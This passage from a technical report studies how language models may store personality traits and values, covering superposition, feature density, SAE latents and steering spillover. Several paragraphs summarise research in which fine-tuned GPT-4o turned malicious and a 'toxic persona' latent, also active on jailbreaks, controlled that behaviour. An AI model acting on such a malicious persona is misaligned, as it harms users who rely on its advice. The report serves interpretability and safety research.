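The theory is therefore compatible with almost any positive cosine unless the number of available dimensions is specified. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* demonstrates this with an artificial dataset of 12 features arranged like the months of the year, so that neighbors are often active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the trained network placed the features in a circle, with neighbors close to each other. With six to ten dimensions it formed antipodal pairs, and with 12 it stored all the features at right angles to each other. The overlap between neighboring features changed with the number of dimensions, even though the data and its correlations stayed the same.

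Evidence from a language model favors the side-by-side arrangement, at least for SAE latents. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) groups latents by how often they are active in the same stretches of text, then tests whether a latent's direction predicts its group, using random directions as a control. The groups correspond to regions of activation space, so latents that occur together tend to lie near each other.

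However, SAEs may exaggerate this effect. If a latent absorbs part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own, latents that occur together can look more alike than the model's own features are. Chanin and colleagues tested for such mixing in SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents, trained on the small open model Gemma 2 2B. They found it in all of the SAEs, though it was much stronger in the narrow ones. Because of this mixing, a single latent that responds to both honesty and agreeableness would be weak evidence that the model itself had merged them.

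### Why the width of the model does not settle the question

A few dozen traits would take up little of a model's space, but their number alone can't decide between the predictions, because they compete for that space with words, facts, grammar and everything else the model represents. In the best solution that Scherlis and colleagues found for their toy model, a little more capacity would be equally valuable for every feature that shares dimensions. Their argument for this rule extends beyond that model, provided that more capacity for a feature never raises the loss and the network can divide the total capacity among features in any way.

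For a merged pair, the rule compares the benefit of separating the two traits with the benefit of using the extra dimension for something else. If the traits are equally important and have a density of 90% and independent values, the formula above shows that a second dimension would lower the loss by p/12, or 0.075. Using that dimension for an antipodal pair of new features, each as important as a trait but with a density of 1%, would lower the loss by about 0.0066. Separating the traits would therefore lower the loss about 11 times as much.

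The advantage of separating the traits shrinks if their values are correlated. It disappears at a correlation of about 0.91, or about 0.56 if the model can fit ten rare features into the extra dimension with negligible interference. The advantage also shrinks if errors on the traits carry less weight. At a tenth of the weight, separating the traits would lower the loss by 0.0075, about the same as storing two rare features and much less than storing ten.

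Confusing dense features increases a model's loss substantially, so the model tends to do better with separate dimensions for traits that are important and vary independently. If traits nearly duplicate each other, or their differences seldom help predict the next word, a shared axis tends to work better. Both outcomes are possible in models of the same width.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, researchers used a network to compress lists of 10,000 words and tracked the directions for the month names and the first ten Roman numerals as they widened the network. When the network was narrow, both groups formed ordered patterns with overlapping directions, and this overlap can help the readout. At one larger width, the months had become orthogonal while the numerals still overlapped, so width alone was not enough to predict both results.

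A network may also use far fewer dimensions than it has. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with 384 dimensions to distinguish ten classes, and varied weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. With the weakest penalty they tested, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and with the strongest, six did. The classes interfered more as this number fell, even though every network had enough dimensions to give each class its own. Making the layer itself narrower had a similar effect.

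Trait directions in language models also seem to occupy a low-dimensional space. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and extracted between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. Between 4 and 19 principal components accounted for 70% of the variance among these vectors. The same procedure with 240 traits also produced a low-dimensional space, whose main component ran from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to ones such as flippant, mercurial and bitter.

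*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for eight styles of reasoning, including planner, solver and verifier. The paper measured the effective rank of the eight directions, which is 8 if each contributes the same amount of distinct information and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. The effective rank ranged from 1.85 to 3.74 across four models.

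These numbers are far below the width of the models, so a general shortage of dimensions cannot explain them. They fit the prediction that a model reserves only a few dimensions for traits, but they do not establish that it merges the traits. The traits may differ in only a few major ways in the training text, in which case more dimensions would help little. The prompts may also add a common element to every vector, such as the effect of playing any role.

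A model may still represent distinctions that a low-dimensional summary leaves out. In the study by Lu and colleagues, 30% of the variance lies outside the leading components. The solver and verifier directions that Herrmann and colleagues extracted have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.75, among the highest they report, but each vector still has a component perpendicular to the other that is about two thirds of its full length. If that component reflects a real difference rather than noise from the prompts, the model has placed the two styles side by side without merging them.

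## When overlap between co-active features is useful

Interference, treated so far only as a source of error, can also make readings more accurate. When two features vary together, the activity of one is evidence about the other, and overlap between their directions can add that evidence to the reading of each. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls this constructive interference. The paper uses the same kind of network as the earlier toy experiments, but trains it on data about which words occur together in real text.

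### Signal and interference in a reading

In this network, the reading of feature i is

x'_i = ReLU( |W_i|² x_i + Σ_j (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

where the sum runs over every other feature j. The first term is the signal, which is what feature i contributes to its own reading, and the sum is the interference. If W_i has length one, the signal alone gives the right value and interference can only spoil it. If W_i is shorter, the signal is too weak, and interference can supply the rest.

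Interference supplies exactly the right amount under one condition, which is easiest to see in a linear network, without the ReLU. With m dimensions, such a network minimizes its squared error by projecting the data onto the first m principal components. The bias accounts for the average values, so x_i now means the deviation of feature i from its average.

Next, consider the covariance matrix of the features, which records how each pair of values varies together. If its rank is at most m, the values vary in at most m independent ways, however many features there are. The projection then loses nothing, and every reading equals the true value:

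|W_i|² x_i + interference = x_i

Subtracting the signal from both sides gives

interference = (1 − |W_i|²) x_i

The interference is therefore proportional to the feature's own value, even though it comes entirely from other features.

A small invented example has three traits and two dimensions. Suppose that agreeableness is always the sum of politeness and generosity, so that the three values vary in only two independent ways. The projection gives each direction a squared length of 2/3. Politeness and generosity lie 120 degrees apart, and agreeableness lies halfway between them, at 60 degrees to each. A speaker with 0.6 for politeness and 0.2 for generosity produces these readings:

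| Trait | True value | Signal | Interference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Generosity | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| Agreeableness | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.8 |

Each trait can be read exactly, even though the cosine between the directions of any two traits is 1/2 or −1/2. This works without a ReLU, even when the traits are active all the time. Three independent features on the same three lines would interfere badly if they were often active, so the cosines alone do not determine whether overlap is harmful.

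The readings are exact only for speakers who fit the pattern. A speaker with 1 for politeness and 0 for the other two traits would get readings of 0.67 for politeness, −0.33 for generosity and 0.33 for agreeableness, because the network cannot store that combination in two dimensions.

Real data follow such patterns only approximately, so the projection loses the variance outside the first m components, which causes errors in the readings. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of these errors, such as small positive readings for absent features. The same network can therefore use some interference and filter out some of the rest.

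### Why weight decay encourages overlap

Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. If a network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each direction needs a length of about one, because the feature's own signal has to produce the whole output value. The sum for n features is then about n.

When WᵀW is a projection onto m dimensions, the squared lengths of the feature vectors sum to only m. This sum is the trace of WᵀW, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. A projection has m eigenvalues of 1, and the rest are 0. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is therefore 1,000, compared with 10,000 if every feature had length 1.

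This difference matters even when the network has a dimension for every feature. In the example above, a network with three dimensions could store the three traits at right angles and also read them exactly. But the squared lengths would then add up to 3, compared with 2 for the overlapping arrangement, so weight decay would favor the overlap.

A calculation that goes beyond the paper extends this to two traits that are only partly correlated. Suppose that both are always active, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of ρ. A linear network has two dimensions for them and minimizes the squared error plus 0.02 times the sum of the squared weights. The scaled sum of the traits has a variance of (1 + ρ)/12, and the scaled difference has a variance of (1 − ρ)/12. The network stores each of these components with strength

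1 − 0.01 / variance

or drops it if this number is negative. Since the difference varies less than the sum, the penalty shrinks it more, and the two trait directions lean towards each other:

| Correlation between the traits | Cosine between their directions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1 |

The penalty of 0.02 is arbitrary, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for traits in a language model. Still, the table shows that strong correlation and a mild penalty on the weights are enough to produce a cosine of several tenths, even without a shortage of dimensions.

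Weight decay does not always increase overlap between features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks with 1,000 independent features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. With strong weight decay, the networks stored roughly as many features as they had dimensions. When they reversed the penalty so that it pushed feature directions towards length one, the networks stored nearly all the features, which overlapped. Independent features have no variance in common, so a network can reduce its weights only by shrinking or dropping some features.

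### Overlap among words in real text

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* bases its main experiments on the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each sample lists which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network had to compress and then recover about 1.6 million of these lists. Each feature is the presence of a word, so all the features and their directions are known.

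The names of the months are an example of useful overlap. In the text, January occurs more often with February and December than with August. The first two principal components of the month data form a circle. A network with 1,000 dimensions learned directions for the months whose first two principal components also form a circle. No two of these directions were orthogonal, yet a linear readout recovered 98% of the variance of the month words.

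Features for seasonal words lie close to features for the months they occur with. When "December" and "Christmas" are both present, "December" raises the reading of "Christmas". When all 12 months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so a passage that lists every month does not produce a false reading of "Christmas".

The clearest evidence that interference helps comes from comparing how well the network recovers a word in context with how well it recovers the word alone. If interference were always harmful, the network would recover words best when they appeared alone. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, it recovered almost none of the variance when the word appeared alone but more than half in real passages. It recovered "Beatles" better in context for 81% of the passages that contained the word. When related words occurred without "Beatles",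 the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false output for "Beatles".

This arrangement makes it hard for the network to represent a word in unusual surroundings. The network could recover the word "mbar", a unit of air pressure, only with help from related words such as "barometric", which made it easier to recover in every passage where it occurred. If a model stored traits this way, it would represent an honest and agreeable speaker well, but might underestimate the honesty of a disagreeable one.

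The paper classifies features by the readout they need. A feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with another feature's and a linear readout can still recover nearly all of its variance. It is in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear readout can do so, as with two independent features in an antipodal pair.

In a network with 800 dimensions and a threshold of half the variance, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words presumably fell short of the threshold with both readouts.

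Frequent words are the closest match to traits in this experiment, but the figure of 522 does not establish that frequent features share space constructively. The definition of linear superposition requires only some overlap, however small, so the figure could include words frequent enough to have a dimension almost to themselves as well as words that depend on their neighbors.

An experiment that varied passage length is more informative about density. In longer passages, more words were active in each sample, but fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear readout could reproduce more of the network's output. More activity means more harmful interference when features are independent, but here it came with stronger shared patterns, and overlap became more useful.

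The effect of weight decay on these networks is less well measured, because the researchers judged it from two-dimensional maps of the word directions and did not measure the overlap itself. With 200 dimensions, the directions for related words, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, which fits the argument about squared lengths.

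### Why earlier networks preferred right angles

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* uses word data whose variance is concentrated in a few principal components. The paper contrasts this with the earlier toy data, in which every component carried a significant share of the variance, so projecting onto a few components lost much of it.

In the experiment with three co-active pairs in two dimensions, at a density of 5%, the sum of the two features in each pair accounts for about 29% of the total variance, and the difference accounts for about 4%. Two dimensions can store only two of the three sums, which together account for about 58% of the variance. A hexagon with a ReLU does better because different pairs are rarely active at the same time.

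One dataset of 12 artificial features, arranged like months, shows both solutions. In narrow networks, the features formed the same circle as in a linear network. At six dimensions, the fewest that can hold 12 features as antipodal pairs, they switched to those pairs, while the linear network kept to the principal components. In still wider networks, the features were at right angles. The two sets of results therefore agree when a network has plenty of room and its only goal is to recover each feature.

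A different training goal can produce overlap no matter how many dimensions are available. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of correlation depends on how the features are distributed and what the network is trained to do. One example is word embeddings, the vectors that a simple model learns for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case with as many dimensions as words. The inner product of two vectors then equals a measure of how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. The vectors of related words overlap even though each word could have its own dimension, because the model is trained to make the inner products match these statistics.

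Karkada and colleagues also deleted the data on how often months occur with each other. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carried enough information to place them. By analogy, a model might learn overlapping directions for honesty and agreeableness because both occur with the same situations and phrases, even if its training text rarely mentioned the two traits together.

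Language models learn to predict the next token, a different task from those of the autoencoder and the embedding model. The circles and curves that Karkada and colleagues derive for months and years still match the internal representations of large language models, but their analysis covers words for times and places, not traits.

### Incidental and structural interference

*Spectral Superposition* distinguishes two reasons why features might share dimensions. Interference is incidental when unrelated features share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, as features for marine biology and abstract algebra might. It is structural when features share dimensions because they are related, as those for the days of the week do. The paper describes incidental sharing as a compression trick that researchers would like to undo, and structural sharing as part of what the model has learned.

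Structural interference is not always constructive. If a model stored honesty and deceit in opposite directions, their overlap would be structural, but neither feature would strengthen the other's readout.

Features can form the same shape for different reasons, so the shape alone is not enough to identify the cause. In an illustration from *Spectral Superposition*, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle because of the rules of the game. Triangles also appear in toy networks whose features are independent, because a triangle packs three features efficiently into a plane. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* proposes comparing the arrangement with the data to see whether overlapping features are also active together.

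Incidental overlap between trait features should look arbitrary and differ from one model to the next, while structural overlap should recur across models and follow the way traits go together in people. Lu and colleagues extracted trait directions from three models and found that the main component had a similarity above 0.81 between any two of them. Part of this agreement may come from applying the same procedure to all three models.

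### Do trait directions follow trait correlations?

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) directly compared a language model with people in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They used a public dataset in which volunteers had rated 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave, and calculated how strongly each pair of scales correlated across characters. They then extracted a direction for each of 385 scales from Qwen 2.5-7B and measured how similar each pair of directions was.

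The correlation between the human and model figures was 0.77 over nearly 74,000 pairs, and removing near-synonyms only lowered it to 0.71. Traits that people see as going together therefore tend to have overlapping directions in this model, which structural interference predicts and incidental interference does not.

The prompts account for some of the match. To bring out a trait, Geng and colleagues told the model to play characters whom the volunteers had rated as extreme on it. Two correlated traits would often share characters, so those characters' other qualities would affect the answers for both traits. On a subset of 220 traits, the correlation was 0.78 with character names and 0.64 without them.

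The trait directions are also approximately low-rank, so a few components explain most of the variation among them. Two components, which Geng and colleagues interpret as intellectual competence and social warmth, explained 59% of the variance. Lu and colleagues studied about 240 traits and needed four components to explain 70% of the variance in two of their models and seven in the third.

These figures describe the directions, but whether interference is constructive depends on the trait values in the training text. The directions could be low-rank because the trait values are, or because the model merged traits that vary separately. Ratings of people are closer to a measure of those values. Geng and colleagues recount that psychologists have used such ratings to reduce an inventory of 18,000 trait terms to five or six broad factors. If the people and characters in a model's training text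 vary in a similar way, overlapping directions would be an efficient way to store their traits.

When overlap between co-active features is useful, a cosine similarity of several tenths between the agreeableness and honesty features would be unsurprising, even in a model with dimensions to spare. Its size would depend on how closely the two traits vary together, how strongly training penalizes large weights, and how many dimensions the model has available.

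The theory cannot yet predict that size. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* does not fully explain mathematically when a network will use interference and when it will filter it out, and its autoencoders must read each feature along the direction in which they store it. The paper also reports clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but that model's training task was to report which words had already occurred, which is close to the autoencoders' task. The paper's features are also words, which are either present or absent, whereas a trait may be a matter of degree. The paper shows that quantities that vary by degree can form orderly patterns without any correlation or superposition.

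## Are traits and values dense features?

The predictions for traits assume that traits are dense, or active nearly all the time. Researchers have measured something close to density for a few trait-related latents in language models. The result for a single latent can be almost 100% in one kind of text and zero in another.

### Relevant, represented or expressed

A trait is relevant at some point in a text if knowing it would help predict what comes next. The model represents the trait at that point if the activations vary with it, and the text expresses the trait if a reader could recognize it from what is written. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for an opinion on a bad poem. Honesty is relevant as soon as the user asks. The reply may open with two sentences on the rhyme scheme that a frank critic and a flatterer would both write. The activations may already differ between the two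 kinds of reply during those sentences, but the text doesn't express honesty or its absence until the assistant gives its verdict on the poem.

The toy models have no such gaps, because the input is the list of feature values and the network has to return the same list. Relevance enters only as each feature's importance. In a language model, two features interfere only when both contribute to the same activation vector, so density should be measured by how often a feature is represented. A trait may be relevant throughout a conversation but represented at only a few points. Many values are relevant only some of the time. Fairness matters when there is something to divide, and political leaning matters when politics comes up.

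In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) borrow a similar distinction from personality psychology between the person (the internal representation), the situation that calls for a trait, and the resulting behavior. They wrote 500 pairs of short texts for each of the Big Five traits. In each pair, someone reacts to the same situation in a high-trait way and a low-trait way. They then searched an SAE of the small open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B for latents that separated the high-trait texts from the low-trait ones, and selected one per trait. The table gives the share of texts in which each latent was active on at least one token.

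| Trait | High-trait texts | Low-trait texts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 40% | 9% |
| Conscientiousness | 69% | 6% |
| Extraversion | 86% | 22% |
| Neuroticism | 64% | 10% |
| Openness | 47% | 20% |

The trait was relevant in all of these situations, but the latents were mostly inactive for low-trait reactions. The agreeableness latent was also inactive in 60% of the agreeable texts. These latents track whether a text expresses the trait more closely than whether the trait is relevant. The percentages are a poor guide to how often the latents are active in ordinary text, because Zhang and colleagues chose situations to suit the traits and kept only latents that were active in at least 20% of either the high-trait or the low-trait texts.

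### Tokens, replies and conversations

A latent that is active on 1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, will be active at least once in 87% of 200-token replies. Whether it counts as sparse or dense therefore depends on whether we measure by token or by reply. Real latents tend to be active in runs, which narrows the gap between the two rates, but the gap can still be very large.

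Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, report how often two latents in Gemma 3 4B, a small open chat model, are active, both by sample and by token. Both latents help switch the model from speaking as a detached assistant to speaking as an immersed character. One is active at least once in 91% to 100% of role-play samples, depending on the character, but on only 1% to 3% of tokens. The other is active in every story, on 21% to 43% of tokens.

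Since each token has its own activation vector, the relevant rate is how often a feature is active per token. This rate can be low even when a trait affects a whole reply, because attention lets later tokens retrieve information stored at earlier ones. There are signs of such storage. According to *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), the strongest activations of a conscientiousness latent fall mainly on full stops, where a clause has just ended, while those of an agreeableness latent also fall on words such as "gently" and "empathy".

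OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes an "assistant persona" latent in GPT-4o. It is most active on the token that marks the start of each assistant message, where it is stronger than any other latent, and it is slightly active on many tokens in the message. The latent is therefore sparse if only strong activity counts, but it may be fairly dense within replies if any value above zero counts.

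### Many authors or one assistant

Pretraining text comes from many authors and characters, some kind and some cruel. After pretraining, developers train the model to speak mostly as one character, the assistant. The same trait can therefore be rare in one body of text and constant in another.

Danilov and colleagues compared three settings: the default assistant, four role-play characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and stories written on request. They checked whether each latent was active at particular positions, such as the tokens between the user's message and the reply, or the word "I". They then identified what a latent does by strengthening and weakening it. Four latents for typical assistant behavior from the middle of the model had these densities, as a share of samples:

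| Behavior that the latent promotes | Assistant | Role-play characters | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting and validating the user | 99.7% | 99.5–100% | 0% |
| Mentioning that it is responding to a request | 96.4% | 45.9–98.1% | 1.8% |
| Asking whether the user has questions | 85.1% | 8.9–100% | 0% |
| Reassuring the user that it is there to help | 85.4% | 8.4–69.3% | 0.1% |

A replication in Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Nine latents for assistant traits and identity had a mean density of 74% for the assistant and 56% for the characters, but at most 0.1% in stories.

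The selection of latents biases these figures both up and down. Danilov and colleagues discarded latents below a minimum density of 40% or 60%, which raises the averages. They also discarded latents whose density was nearly the same in every setting, which would have excluded any trait that was always active. In the assistant and role-play samples, the user always expressed an emotion, so there was nearly always someone to comfort.

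A latent's density depends heavily on the mix of text. A latent that is active in every assistant reply and nowhere else has a density of 100% in a chat log. If assistant replies make up 1% of the training text, its density there is only 1%, which is low enough for the toy models to predict superposition.

A feature that is always on at the same strength needs no dimension. If the assistant were always equally helpful, the model would need a dimension for helpfulness only to distinguish the assistant from other speakers. Training a model to have one consistent character can therefore make a trait denser while reducing the variation that causes interference.

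### Presence-coding and value-coding

Describing a feature as dense or sparse also assumes that it has an off state. That assumption fits "the text is in French" better than agreeableness, which may have some value for every speaker. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes the two cases, calling a representation presence-coding if a linear classifier can recover from it whether something is there, and value-coding if a linear readout can recover a continuous quantity, such as a coordinate or an angle.

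The paper demonstrates value-coding in a small network that learned a vector for each of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. Given two cities, the network had to output their relative position, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. An efficient solution is to store each city's coordinates and subtract them. The researchers fitted a linear readout of the coordinates on some of the cities, and it recovered 98% of the variance on the others. The cities formed a map of the country when plotted along the readout's two directions.

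Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so no city occurred more often with its neighbors than with distant cities. Co-activation therefore cannot explain the map. Superposition cannot explain it either, because two dimensions are enough to represent two coordinates separately.

In the second experiment, a network learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 plus 5 is 3. The network stored sines and cosines of angles, so the numbers formed circles. The researchers then checked whether the networks used these quantities by removing parts of the stored vectors:

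| Parts kept | Accuracy on the map | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93% | 94% |
| Everything except those directions | 22% | 3% |

The value-coding directions took up less than a tenth of the available dimensions but did most of the work.

A language model could represent characters the way a map represents cities. If it stored a few quantities such as warmth and competence, each character would be a point, and similar characters would be close together even without interference. Trait directions could then be like compass bearings. North and north-east have a cosine of 0.71 because both are directions in the same two coordinates, not because two separate features have to share limited dimensions.

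### Why signed quantities resist sharing

Suppose agreeableness runs from −1 for a hostile speaker to 1 for a very agreeable one, with 0 as the average. Two features that only code presence can share a line as an antipodal pair, pointing in opposite directions, because a negative reading of either one must be an error and a ReLU can remove it. A negative reading of agreeableness may be correct, so its readout has to stay linear and also picks up any other feature on the same line.

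In the two-feature toy model, this is enough to rule out sharing, because a signed trait already uses both the positive and negative halves of its dimension. If the trait shares that dimension with an equally important rare feature of density p, and both directions have length one, the trait's reading is wrong by the rare feature's full value whenever that feature is active. This gives an average squared error of p/3, slightly more than the p/3 − p²/4 from dropping the rare feature. Sharing is therefore worse even without counting the errors in the rare feature's own reading.

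With several traits, the argument holds however the values are read. A linear map from k independent quantities to fewer than k dimensions always leaves at least one combination of changes that has no effect on the activations. For example, the three directions at 120 degrees cancel when all three features are on. Sparse features rarely have this problem. Traits that always have a value and vary independently need one dimension each. If their values are correlated, they need as many dimensions as there are independent ways in which they vary.

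It is uncertain whether models store traits as signed quantities. Zhang and colleagues could raise or lower each trait by adding or subtracting the direction of a single latent, which fits a signed scale. But OpenAI found that adding latents typical of helpful answers could restore good behavior in a version of GPT-4o that had turned malicious, while subtracting many of the same latents from the original model had only a limited ability to make it malicious. If helpfulness and malice were opposite ends of one scale, subtracting helpfulness should have much the same effect as adding malice.

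### Dense latents in Gemma 2 2B

SAEs provide another way to look for dense features. Some of their latents are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers had wondered whether these were by-products of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, counting a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, but dense latents appeared again when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents. The model's own activations therefore contain directions that are in use much of the time.

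Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. Each pair appears to represent two halves of one quantity, unlike an antipodal pair in a toy network, where two unrelated features share a line. An SAE latent's activation cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to cover the whole line. One would expect such pairs if the model gave a signed, dense quantity its own dimension.

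Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents that they could explain into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | The distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | The current subject, with a meaning that differs between texts |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the choice of the next token, some of which regulate how confident the prediction is |
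| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| PCA | The main direction of variation in the activations |

None of these classes is a personality trait or a value, but this is only weak evidence against dense traits because the classes cover less than half of the dense latents. The experiments also used general text, without the single assistant character that makes some traits frequent. The removal test used the model's last layer, where many dense latents help to produce the next token, whereas researchers usually extract traits from the middle layers. Some very dense latents may have no readable meaning. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a family of latents that are active on more than 90% of tokens and have no clear semantic content.

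The position latents are the best precedent for a dense trait. Sun and colleagues argue that a model may keep position in a fixed direction because position is always relevant to the next token. The same argument would apply to a trait that was relevant at every token.

### Could context-binding latents carry dispositions?

The context-binding latents look like the most promising place to find a trait. They occur mainly in the middle layers and stay active over long stretches of text, as a speaker's hostility or candor might. Within a pair, the active latent often changes when the topic does. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

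Sun and colleagues tested whether these latents affect the output by strengthening one member of a pair while the model continued a text. A second model then judged which member's typical passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when those passages came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The latents seem to work like labels that the model reassigns in each text.

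A trait direction has to keep the same meaning across texts. Researchers extract it by averaging over many questions, so a label that stood for honesty in one answer and healthcare in the next would largely cancel out. A model could still use such labels to distinguish an honest speaker from a dishonest one, and the usual extraction methods would miss this. Sun and colleagues did not rule out that the latents have some general but obscure meaning, and they did not test for tone or attitude, so the latents could still be linked to dispositions.

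### Sparse persona latents

The latents with the clearest effect on a model's character appear to be sparse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in narrow fields such as car maintenance, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared its SAE latents before and after fine-tuning and tested the 1,000 whose activity rose most. Ten of these strongly controlled the malicious behavior. The most effective was a "toxic persona" latent, and several others concerned sarcasm.

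In pretraining text, the toxic persona latent activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules), especially those that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. It is barely active on ordinary requests. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related latents in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency.

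The SAE for GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents, of which exactly 64 are active on each token. The average latent is therefore active on about one token in 33,000. Individual latents can be far from this average, and Wang and colleagues note that many of their ten latents encode properties shared by long passages. They do not report how often the toxic persona latent is active.

Nobody appears to have published how often trait or persona latents are active per token of ordinary text. The closest published substitutes are the figures from Danilov and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, but both count texts or selected positions. There seem to be no frequencies of any kind for latents that represent values such as honesty or fairness. The data may be easy to obtain. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, supplied the densities for Gemma 2 2B and also hosts the SAEs from *Finding "misaligned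 persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), which found similar latents in Llama and Qwen models.

A latent that is rarely active could still represent a dense feature, because SAE training favors sparse latents. Suppose agreeableness has a normally distributed value on every token, and a latent activates only when that value is more than two standard deviations above the mean. The latent would be active on only 2.3% of tokens. An SAE may also split one feature among several latents, each active on only some of the tokens where the feature is present. Danilov and colleagues assume a split into two or three. The SAE's training text also matters. In a preliminary comparison, the project on Llama and Qwen found fewer latents related to malicious behavior with an SAE trained only on pretraining text than with SAEs also trained on chats.

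A more direct measurement would skip the latents and project the activations of many tokens onto the trait direction. A large cluster at one baseline value, with a few tokens far from it, would indicate a sparse feature that encodes whether the trait is present, while a broad spread would indicate a dense quantity. Sun and colleagues used this method to study position, because a direction may carry information even when its latent is inactive.

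A feature's density can also change after the model has learned the feature's direction. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, although their tests detected no malicious answers at that level. If such a feature keeps the direction it had when it was rare, its overlap with other features, which used to do little harm, will cause interference much more often.

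### Predicted arrangements

The premise that traits are always active is therefore too simple. Villainous personas seem sparse in most text, assistant traits are dense in assistant replies and nearly absent from stories, and broad qualities such as warmth may take some value in all text. The theory makes a different prediction for each kind. The table assumes each feature is important enough for the model to store, and its examples are guesses about where particular traits belong.

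| Density | Relation to other features | Kind of value | Predicted arrangement | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Independent | Present or absent | Shares dimensions, with small and mostly negative overlaps | A villainous persona and an unrelated topic |
| Sparse | Co-active | Present or absent | Right angles if there is room, side by side if there is less, merged if there is very little | Two kinds of sarcasm |
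| Sparse | Mutually exclusive | Present or absent | Opposite directions, at no cost | Playing a dog and playing a robot |
| Sparse | Independent | Signed | Shares dimensions only if later layers can work out which feature is active | Being for or against a policy |
| Dense | Independent | Present or absent | Nearly its own dimension | Whether the assistant is speaking, in a mix of chats and other text |
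| Dense | Independent | Signed | One dimension each, at right angles | Warmth and competence |
| Dense | Correlated | Signed | Right angles if there is room and little penalty on weights, otherwise overlap, or merging if the traits are near duplicates | Agreeableness and honesty |
| Dense | Any | Nearly constant | No dimension, because a bias supplies the value | Helpfulness within assistant replies |

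## What an edit to one trait does to the others

An edit can raise a model's honesty reading without changing its agreeableness reading if the model stores the two traits in separate dimensions, but both readings move together if the model has merged them. Between these extremes, spillover (the change in other traits when someone edits one) depends on the angle between the traits' directions, the kind of edit and which features are active at the time.

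This report derives its calculations from the toy model's formulas, except where it names a source. Feature directions have length one unless an example gives another length.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds δW_i to the activation vector, where δ is the strength of the edit. Before any bias or ReLU, the reading of another feature j changes by

change in the reading of j = δ (W_i · W_j)

The target's own reading changes by δ. These amounts are the same on every token, whatever the text is about.

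Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extend this to any edit in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. If steering changes the activation vector from h to x, the collateral change in a feature with direction f is f · (x − h). They define collateral damage as the mean square of this change over all the features the editor did not mean to move. When they steered the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, its accuracy on six benchmarks fell as their estimate of the damage rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9.

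Steering harder does not make an edit more selective. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* that the effect on the target and the leakage into other values grow in proportion, because the inner products fix their ratio. They collect these inner products in a Gram matrix, G. If a user asks for more emphasis on value i alone, plain steering also moves value j, by G_ji times as much.
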